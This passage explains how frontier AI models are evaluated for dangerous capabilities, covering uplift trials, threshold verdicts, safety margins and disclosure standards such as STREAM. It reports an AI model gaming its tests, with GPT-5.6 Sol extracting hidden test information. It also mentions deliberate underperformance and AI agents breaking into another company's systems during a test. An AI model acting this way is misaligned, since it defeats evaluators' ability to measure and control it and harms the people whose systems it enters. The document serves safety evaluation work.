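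Removing safeguards may matter less if people can get around them. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure comes from an AI model's reading of participants' notes, and someone who gave up after a refusal might not have mentioned it. A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of the AI with and without refusals.

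### Trials with 2026 models

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. The estimate of 1.4 therefore applies to models that are now more than a year old, used by people with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a newer trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Because this was a written task for skilled people, it doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

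Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using earlier trials to estimate how the two are related. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a set level. This would save months, but it needs many comparable trials, and only a few exist. A formula based on written tasks would also have predicted a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

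### A trial that measures dose-response

A better trial would randomly assign people to several levels of AI access instead of two, with everything else the same. For example, everyone could spend 20 hours a week in the laboratory, with groups allowed to use AI for 0, 2, 8 or 20 of those hours. The AI models, training and safeguards would match the threat model and stay fixed throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in the fifth week. This was realistic, but it meant the AI group had more capable AI help towards the end.

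The researchers would record each person's hours, tokens, messages and uploaded images. These invented results show why they need to:

| Hours of AI allowed per week | Hours actually used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 28% |
| 8 | 8 | 38% |
| 20 | 9 | 39% |

By assigned hours, the benefit seems to reach a plateau after eight. But the last group used AI for only one more hour than the group before it, so the trial reveals almost nothing about what 20 hours of use would do. A simple curve that fits all four rows by actual use is

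ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.39 + 0.41 × ln(1 + h)

where p is the chance of success and h the hours used per week. For 20 hours it predicts 46%. That figure is an extrapolation, and a further group could check it if coaches encouraged people to use AI for the whole time.

Researchers need to choose the outcome measure before the trial starts and use the same one for every group. Completing the whole procedure is the measure closest to the harm, but researchers learn little from it when almost everyone fails. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the procedure into independent segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. The share of segments completed would then be a second outcome measure.

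Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone. A model can't do the physical work, but it can write the plan. Comparing its plan with those of the assisted participants would show how much of the model's ability the participants failed to draw out. The researchers' main measure of uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Both rates should accompany the ratio, because an increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but adds less than half a percentage point to each attacker's chance of success.

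The number of people the trial needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. For two groups of equal size, it is roughly

n per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The values z₁ and z₂ set the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed effects, and both are 1.645 if each rate is 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for missing no more than 5% of effects, because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm.

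| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% | 45 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 440 |
| 20% | 40% | 110 |
| 55% | 69% | 255 |

The laboratory trial, with about 76 people per group, was large enough to detect a fivefold increase in completing the core sequence but far too small to detect a doubling. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, which works well if the expected effect is very large. To detect a doubling, however, a trial needs a quarter as many people if the success rate without AI is 20% than if it is 6.6%. Researchers should therefore measure that rate in a pilot before choosing the task and sample size.

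Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal significance tests suit uplift studies, because people vary so much and the samples are small. They prefer to observe in detail how participants use AI and where they fail. This approach explains results well, and it revealed the red-button problem. But a developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold also needs an estimate of the effect's size, which a study of ten people can't provide.

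With four groups of 110, the example trial would need 440 people. If each worked 156 hours at $28 an hour, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid for non-programming tasks, wages alone would cost about $1.9 million. Groups of this size would be large enough to compare the highest level of AI help with no AI if that help doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%. Distinguishing a 28% success rate from a 38% one by comparing only the two groups with those rates would take about 470 people in each. Fitting one curve to all four groups uses the data more efficiently, provided the curve has roughly the right shape.

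## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed

After collecting the scores, capability curves and any uplift trial results, evaluators have to compare them with the threshold. Under the simplest rule, a model crosses the threshold if its score reaches the trigger and otherwise does not. A model that falls just short with a small budget and a hastily built scaffold then gets the same "no" as one that fails every task at any budget. Evaluators therefore need a third verdict for cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

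### Three verdicts

Let T be the trigger score, and suppose evaluators have a low and a high estimate of what the model would score with the attacker's resources.

| Estimates | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The low estimate is at or above T | Crossed |
| The high estimate is below T | Ruled out |
| The low estimate is below T, but the high one isn't | Cannot be ruled out |

The low estimate should rest on what the model has actually done, because a success proves ability and a forecast doesn't. It is the measured score minus an allowance for chance:

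low = S − 1.645 × SE

where S is the measured score and SE its standard error. The high estimate also has to cover what the test left out:

high = S + g × log₁₀(attacker's budget / tested budget) + e + 1.645 × SE

Here g is the slope of the capability curve in points per tenfold increase in budget, and e is the number of points that evaluators expect better elicitation to add. The factor 1.645 makes the high estimate a one-sided 95% estimate, so it will be too low only 5% of the time if the rest of the formula is right.

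Evaluators can easily underestimate the standard error. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one way this happens. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. This captures the variation between attempts at the same problem, but not all the variation between problems. Suppose a model always solves 8 of 20 problems and never solves the other 12. Resampling its attempts gives 40% every time, so the standard error appears to be zero. But a different set of 20 problems could easily have given 30% or 50%, and the standard error that allows for this is about 11 percentage points.

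### A worked case

In this invented case, the trigger is 50%. The model attempts about 270 tasks once each and scores 41%, with a standard error of 3 points. Its score is still rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in budget. The attacker can spend ten times as much as the evaluators did, and the evaluators think better elicitation would add 5 points.

| Step | Points added | Running total |
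|---|---|---|
| Measured score | | 41% |
| Ten times the budget | 10 | 51% |
| Better elicitation | 5 | 56% |
| Allowance for chance | 4.9 | 61% |

The high estimate is about 61% and the low estimate about 36%, so the evaluators can't rule out the ability. If they had allowed only for chance, their high estimate would have been 46% and they would have wrongly cleared the model.

The calculation assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, so the next tenfold increase adds as many points as the last one did. If it adds only 5 points, the high estimate falls to 56%, which doesn't change the verdict.

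It also assumes that the effects of budget and elicitation add up, which may be wrong. A better scaffold could help the model make use of a long attempt, so that each tenfold increase in budget adds 15 points instead of 10. Or it could save tokens the model used to waste. The larger budget and the better scaffold would then partly fix the same problem, and together they would add less than 15 points. Addition also fails near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 90% can't gain 15 points. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the sum in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which never gives a score above 100%. In this case the central estimate changes only from 56% to 57%.

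The 61% figure is calculated as if both corrections were exact, but they are partly guesswork. Suppose the standard errors are 4 points for the budget correction and 5 points for the elicitation correction, and the errors are independent. The combined standard error is then √(3² + 4² + 5²), or about 7 points, which raises the high estimate to 68%.

The forecast's central estimate of 56% is above the trigger, but the model's highest observed score is 41%, so the forecast alone doesn't establish that the model has crossed the threshold. It is a strong reason to run the test again at the attacker's budget, on a random sample of the tasks if the full set costs too much. In the meantime, the developer can apply the stronger safeguards without claiming to know that the model needs them.

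### If the curve has flattened

Now suppose that the last doubling of the budget added almost nothing, so the curve has reached a plateau. The attacker's extra money no longer helps, and the high estimate is

41 + 0 + 5 + 4.9 = 50.9%

The high estimate is still about one point above the trigger, so the test does not rule the ability out. If the other figures are right, using about 410 tasks instead of 270 would shrink the allowance for chance to 4 points and lower the high estimate to the trigger, so slightly more than 410 would rule the ability out. When the curve was rising, no number of tasks could have done this, because the central estimate was above the trigger.

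But the 5 points for elicitation are still a guess. If that guess has a standard error of 5 points, the high estimate is 56%, and even unlimited tasks would lower it only to 54%. The evaluators would do better to spend their money on elicitation than on more tasks. They could ask a second team to improve the score on new tasks, check their method on models with a known hidden ability, or record how far the best scores of earlier models rose in the six months after release.

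The plateau has to be genuine as well. If the model merely gave up early, the first calculation may still apply.

### Safety margins

A developer can do the same arithmetic before the test. Suppose 50% is the score at which the ability would become dangerous in the attacker's hands, and the allowances for budget, elicitation and chance come to 20 points. The developer can then set the trigger for the measured score at 30%, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points. The developer should not also add the allowances to the model's score, because that would count them twice.

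The margin may also have to last until the next test. If token prices fall to a quarter by then, the attacker's budget will buy four times as many tokens. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the margin would need another 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 points. That would make the margin 26 points and the trigger 24%.

Measure 4.1 in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign the code to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for three sources of uncertainty. The first is change in the risk itself, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The second is error in the assessment, where the examples are "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments".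 The third is the chance that safeguards fail or that someone gets around them.

So the Code names the elicitation gap as a reason for a margin. It requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't set a number of points, so one developer could comply with a margin of 5 points and another with 25. Measure 7.2 makes a developer's choice easier to challenge, because developers must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would stop holding. In the worked case, one such condition would be a fall in token prices. Measure 4.2 also requires developers to act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a developer whose model is just under the trigger and improving with every new scaffold should already be preparing.

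### How scoring rules change the verdict

All these calculations start from a measured score, but evaluators sometimes disagree about which attempts count as successes. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests in one task, and extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in another.

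The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. The table applies an invented trigger of 100 hours to the results, using the ends of METR's 95% intervals as the low and high estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Ruled out |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cannot be ruled out |
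| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Crossed, on the point estimate |

So the same attempts produce all three verdicts. The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how much honest work the model has been shown to do, but it assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, when it may have been able to do some of them properly. 11.3 hours is therefore too low to serve as a high estimate for ruling out a danger. Counting cheating as success makes the opposite mistake, since copying an answer is no evidence that the model could have worked it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the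 longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. A better solution is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, though a model may find new loopholes. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible approach when the main test fails, but the verdict then depends partly on figures from the company whose model is being tested. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change any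 conclusions as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and places Sol below High, the lower of the two levels.

How refusals are scored can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI uses 60 multiple-choice questions to test the practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat, and sets the trigger at 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if every refusal or evasive answer counts as a success. Those percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions, a difference of 16 answers. Leaving those 16 out gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the trigger.

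OpenAI uses the higher figure because it wants a conservative upper estimate. This makes sense for a single verdict but can make comparisons between models misleading. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its adjusted scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. A model trained to refuse everything would get an adjusted score of 100%. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse avoids this problem, and OpenAI does so in its tests of the Critical level in biology.

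### What developers have done when they were unsure

Anthropic reached the middle verdict in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stronger safeguards than the one before. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it applied them as a precaution.

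Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved more modestly and wasn't close to the ASL-3 threshold. A verdict of "cannot be ruled out" therefore applies only to one model and one threshold, so evaluators have to decide separately for each pair.

The policy behind this decision required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it, as the company's announcement put it. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them, but warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. The precautionary period may therefore cover much of the time the model is in use.

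Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing prompts possibly intended to help make a bioweapon, and sending suspicious requests to experts for review. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

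OpenAI soon made the precautionary rating routine. It gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same reason. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, Astra scored above the trigger on three of OpenAI's four tests for High in biology. The company still called the classification precautionary, because laboratory trials with people might change it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went further and began planning as though each new model could reach High. This removes the risk of missing a dangerous model at that level, but readers can no longer learn much about a particular model from the verdict.

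Anthropic reached the opposite verdict in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to publishing sabotage risk reports for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This commitment makes the verdict matter less, because Anthropic does much of the extra work either way.

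### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra is the clearest public example of a developer resolving its doubt about whether a threshold was crossed. OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

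When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out this level, it cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. It gave no scores and called the evaluations preliminary. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI describes the evidence for its final decision but doesn't date each test, so we can't tell exactly which results arrived between the two dates.

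One important result came from a replacement for ExploitBench, a test that was no longer useful. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Some of that score could have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

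Expert-led trials came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with their source code and standard research tools. Astra ran at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 copies of itself to help. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, which made it an easier target than the threshold describes. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

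Results from outside testers were less clear-cut. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp improvement over Sol on tests against real software and hardware, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

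The failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel the successes in OpenAI's, because a single valid success is enough to show that a model can do a particular task. The tests also supplied different resources, such as public internet access, which only OpenAI's had. It is harder to decide whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" hardened systems, because the policy doesn't specify a number. OpenAI judged that all its evidence together met the threshold.

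The Astra system card contains every kind of verdict for the same model:

| Area and level | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Crossed | Successful attacks on hardened targets, plus benchmarks |
| Biology and chemistry, High | Treated as crossed | Three of four tests above the trigger |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Ruled out | None of four tests reached the trigger |
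| AI self-improvement, High | Ruled out | Below the trigger on a test of debugging real research |

The verdict on whether Astra reaches Critical in biology deserves some caution. On the closest of the four tests, which involves predicting how well altered viral shells assemble, Astra scored 0.528, below the trigger of 0.600. OpenAI calls that trigger preliminary and says setting one was difficult for each of the other three tests. The 0.072 margin is wide enough only if better elicitation would have raised the score by less than that.

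### Can a test rule anything out?

If every result is only a lower bound, it may seem that no test can show that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt, a larger budget or an untried scaffold might always reveal it. Evaluators who fully accepted this argument could never return the verdict "ruled out", only "crossed" or "cannot be ruled out".

Barnett and Thiergart come close to this position, but they make a possible exception for human misuse. They mainly demand that developers publish the assumptions behind a verdict that a model is safe and let outside experts review them. If the justification is inadequate, they think regulators should stop development, even when no test has found anything dangerous. They argue that without a justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests it took.

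One reply is that a safety decision rarely needs an absolute limit on a model's ability, only a limit on what a particular attacker could do with it. If the attacker is a lone user with $1,000 and ordinary access, evaluators can spend $10,000 per task, remove the refusals and fine-tune the model. If the model still fails and its score has stopped rising with extra spending, the user is unlikely to succeed with less. This comparison is weaker when the attacker is a state, which may have better specialists than the evaluators, and it doesn't help when the concern is what the model might do on its own. It will also go out of date as the attacker's tools improve. No allowance for budget or elicitation accounts for a model that deliberately underperforms.

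Another reply is that evidence can accumulate without becoming proof. If ten teams fail to elicit an ability, we can be more confident that the model lacks it than if only one team fails, particularly if their methods have worked on other models. METR's verdict on Sol relied on this kind of indirect evidence. Barnett and Thiergart would answer that such confidence needs a track record of accurate predictions, which didn't exist when they wrote in 2024. They would add that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build one.

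They also question whether a safety margin can protect against the next model. A margin works only if warning signs appear well before the danger. If an ability and its early signs emerge together, a model could go from far below the trigger to far above it between two tests. Nobody can yet predict the size of that jump, so a margin based on past progress may be too small.

### The cost of a false alarm

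The strongest practical argument against treating every doubt as a danger is the disruption it causes. Astra shows how large this can be even before release. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until they met new security requirements. The possible Critical rating also led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The rating did not cause all of the disruption, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

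Safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI admits that they can also disrupt defensive security work, so a false alarm can leave software less safe. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were narrower. Anthropic called false positives inevitable but expected them to affect only a small range of requests, and it exempted some vetted customers.

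A developer can weigh these costs against the danger with a simple rule. A safeguard is worth having if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has the ability, H is the expected harm the safeguard would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. They are worthwhile if p is above 5%. Withholding the model altogether costs another $1 billion and would prevent another $2 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%.

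In the worked case with the rising curve, the central estimate was 56% with a standard error of about 7 points, so the probability that the model would reach the trigger with the attacker's resources is roughly 80%. In the case with the plateau, the central estimate was 46% with a standard error of about 6 points, so the probability is roughly 25%. Both cases get the verdict "cannot be ruled out", but given these invented costs, the developer should withhold the first model and release the second with safeguards. The probabilities are no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate them. The calculation also equates reaching the trigger with having the dangerous ability, which overstates what a proxy test can show.

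The same rule explains part of the disagreement with Barnett and Thiergart. They would halt development when the assumptions are unjustified, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic released their models with stronger safeguards. The companies' choice makes sense if the safeguards work, which developers also have to establish with tests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses other protections, such as classifiers and account monitoring. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability must therefore also estimate how often an attacker would get past all of the protections, and that estimate too depends on how many attempts the testers made.

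## Reporting the result so that others can compare it

Readers know how many attempts the evaluators allowed and how long they worked on the scaffold only if the evaluators publish it. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 20% on a cyber test with a trigger score of 50%. The model may be weak, or the test may have cut off every attempt too early. To tell which, a reader needs to know what resources the attacker could have, what resources the evaluators supplied, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Even then, 20% is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the score of human experts on the same tasks.

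### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and non-profit groups.

| Group | Criteria | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, a sample question |
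| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, the graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards, the elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human results, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

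No single test has to meet more than 23 of the criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when an AI model does.

Developers meet the first elicitation criterion by identifying the version they tested and, if they released a different one, estimating how the two differ in ability. For the second, they report which safeguards were active, how hard the evaluators tried to get around them, and how much refusals affected the result. The third covers prompts, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and sampling methods such as keeping the best of several answers.

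Graders give a report one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and otherwise nothing. A report must contain everything on a criterion's minimum list to earn half a point, and also all or most of a longer list to earn the full point. The limit on tokens or time appears only on the longer list, so a developer can earn half a point for describing its elicitation methods without revealing the token budget, and might earn the full point if it supplied everything else. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders lack enough information to scrutinise a test unless its report fully meets every criterion, but a report could do so under their grading rules and still omit the budget.

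Under STREAM, a report doesn't need a capability curve either, but it should give results under other test conditions or explain why there are none. In an invented example from the standard, a model scores 47.3% with the usual set-up, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with a larger resource limit and the best of five answers. Because the last step changes two things, readers can't tell how much each contributed to the extra 11 points.

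The criterion on ruling abilities in or out is more useful for threshold decisions. In another example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer decides in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, while a score above it would only mean that more testing is needed. A reader who knows this rule can check whether the developer followed it.

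STREAM grades the description of a test, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for others to notice the faults.

### What three leading developers reported

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports as some of the most detailed of spring 2025 and finished the comparison that October. The companies couldn't have followed STREAM because it didn't exist when they published the reports.

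For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required information for at least one test. Only eight criteria were fully met for any test. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

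None of the reports fully described its elicitation. They also lacked sample questions and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because these could help attackers or competitors.

One of their examples shows how the answer format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to find every correct answer. In that harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling, although the two versions also had slightly different questions. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers couldn't have known how much it mattered, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended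 method.

The Gemini report shows why test scores need a baseline. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that scores had improved but not whether they were high. When Reed and colleagues added published results from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. However, the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favors the model.

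All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams before finalising them. Three reports from one spring can't show what developers disclose now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra, for instance, gives the trigger scores for its biology tests, which partly fills one of the gaps they found.

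A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute included more companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described elicitation methods. The entries for the other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, read "Not Mentioned". Those companies may have done careful elicitation without publishing it, but outsiders could not assume so when interpreting a low score.

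Even the three that described their methods are hard to compare. According to the same table, OpenAI counted a success on some cyber tests if any of 12 attempts worked, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 72% with 12 attempts and 99% with 50. OpenAI also listed scaffolding, prompting and custom training without specifying which tests used them.

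Google DeepMind's description of its tests of machine-learning research was more informative. It gave budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so a reader can see that the evaluators varied the length of the runs but kept the total time almost the same.

### What academic papers leave out

*Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, found much larger gaps in academic research. The figures here come from its September revision. The study identified 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields including medicine, law, programming and education, out of 112,303 papers published mostly between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model sorted the papers and extracted the details. Most of this research isn't about dangerous capabilities, but people may cite it as evidence of what AI can't do.

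The study had access to the full text of only about a quarter of the papers. The table shows how many of those papers disclosed each detail, counting only the papers to which that detail applied.

| Detail | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

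Complete disclosure rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The papers with readable full text weren't a random sample, so the rates could differ in the rest. *Frontier Lag* also cites an earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals. Of those, 96.9% named the model version but only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access, so readers usually can't tell whether it could have looked up the answer.

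The study also illustrates how small shortfalls can add up. Suppose a test falls short in nine ways, such as the choice of model, reasoning effort, tools and scaffold, and each shortfall leaves the model with 95% of the performance it would otherwise have had. If the effects are independent, the remaining share is

0.95^9 ≈ 63%

If each shortfall leaves 90%, the share is 0.90^9, or about 39%.

*Frontier Lag* calls independence a simplification, because the settings interact and can compensate for one another. For example, extra tokens might let a model recover from mistakes caused by a poor scaffold. Elsewhere, the study compares the settings to nine ceilings, the lowest of which limits the model. Nine settings at 95% each would therefore reduce performance by 5% if only the lowest ceiling matters, or by 37% if the shortfalls multiply.

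An example based on a programming benchmark has a similar weakness. It starts from a published score of 80.8% and applies nine downgrades to reach 9.9%. Nobody measured the final score, and six of the nine steps are estimates. Several steps switch to a different model, so the example doesn't show how much of the drop comes from poor elicitation and how much from a weaker model.

### A model disclosure

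The disclosure below is for an invented cyber test. The attacker is the lone user from the earlier example, who has $1,000 and ordinary paid access. The threat model assumes defenders would stop this user after ten attempts.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Lone user, $1,000 and up to ten attempts per target |
| Tasks | 100, none of them used for tuning |
| Model version | Model C, as released on 3 March, highest reasoning effort |
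| Safeguards | Classifiers off, refusals removed |
| Scaffold | Public scaffold, version 2.1 |
| Tools | Command line, debugger, web search with published solutions blocked |
| Token budget | 20 million per attempt |
| Attempts | Ten per task, one success is enough |
| Feedback | The model learns whether it has broken in, as the attacker would |
| Fine-tuning dose | 100 sample solutions, 1 million tokens |
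| Cost | $85,000, at $5 per million tokens |
| Staff effort | 240 hours, of which the last 80 added 1 point on the tuning tasks |
| Curve | 24% of tasks solved by 5 million tokens per attempt, 30% by 10 million, 32% by 20 million |
| Plateau | Not reached, the last doubling added 2 points |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 23% to 41% |
| Invalid runs | 2%, from provider errors and one loophole, all repaired and repeated |
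| Trigger score | 50%, set before the test |

A reader can use this information to check the verdict. Ten attempts of 20 million tokens cost up to $1,000, so the test used as many tokens as the attacker could buy, and the high estimate needs no correction for budget. Adding 5 points for better elicitation and 7.7 for chance to the measured 32% gives a high estimate of about 45%, which rules out the ability for this attacker. The entry on staff effort gives some support for the small elicitation allowance, since the last 80 hours of tuning barely helped, though a reader might still think 5 points too few.

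Readers can also use the curve to estimate how long the verdict might last. A gain of 2 points per doubling is about 7 points per tenfold increase, so if token prices fell roughly sixfold, the same budget would raise the high estimate to the trigger. With the token count and price, readers can also compare this result with another model's at equal tokens or equal spending.

If the developer leaves out the number of attempts, many readers could work out a minimum average from the cost. One attempt at each of 100 tasks could use at most 2 billion tokens, which would cost $10,000. A bill of $85,000 therefore means an average of at least 8.5 attempts per task.

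If the developer leaves out the cost as well, readers can draw opposite conclusions from the published score. One reader assumes that the test matched the threat model's ten attempts, and concludes that the model is too weak to help this attacker. Another assumes a single attempt per task, and could reasonably conclude that the test was weak and that the attacker would get the model over the 50% trigger. A model that succeeds half the time on 64 of the tasks, and never on the others, would score about 32% with one attempt and about 64% with ten.

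Most of these entries take little work to produce. Evaluators who log their tuning already have the settings and hours, and they can draw the curve from completed runs. *Frontier Lag* estimates that its three core disclosures (the exact model version, the level of ability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on) would take about 500 characters. Human baselines take more work, and STREAM accepts a reasoned explanation from developers who can't provide a baseline.

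### Which details to publish

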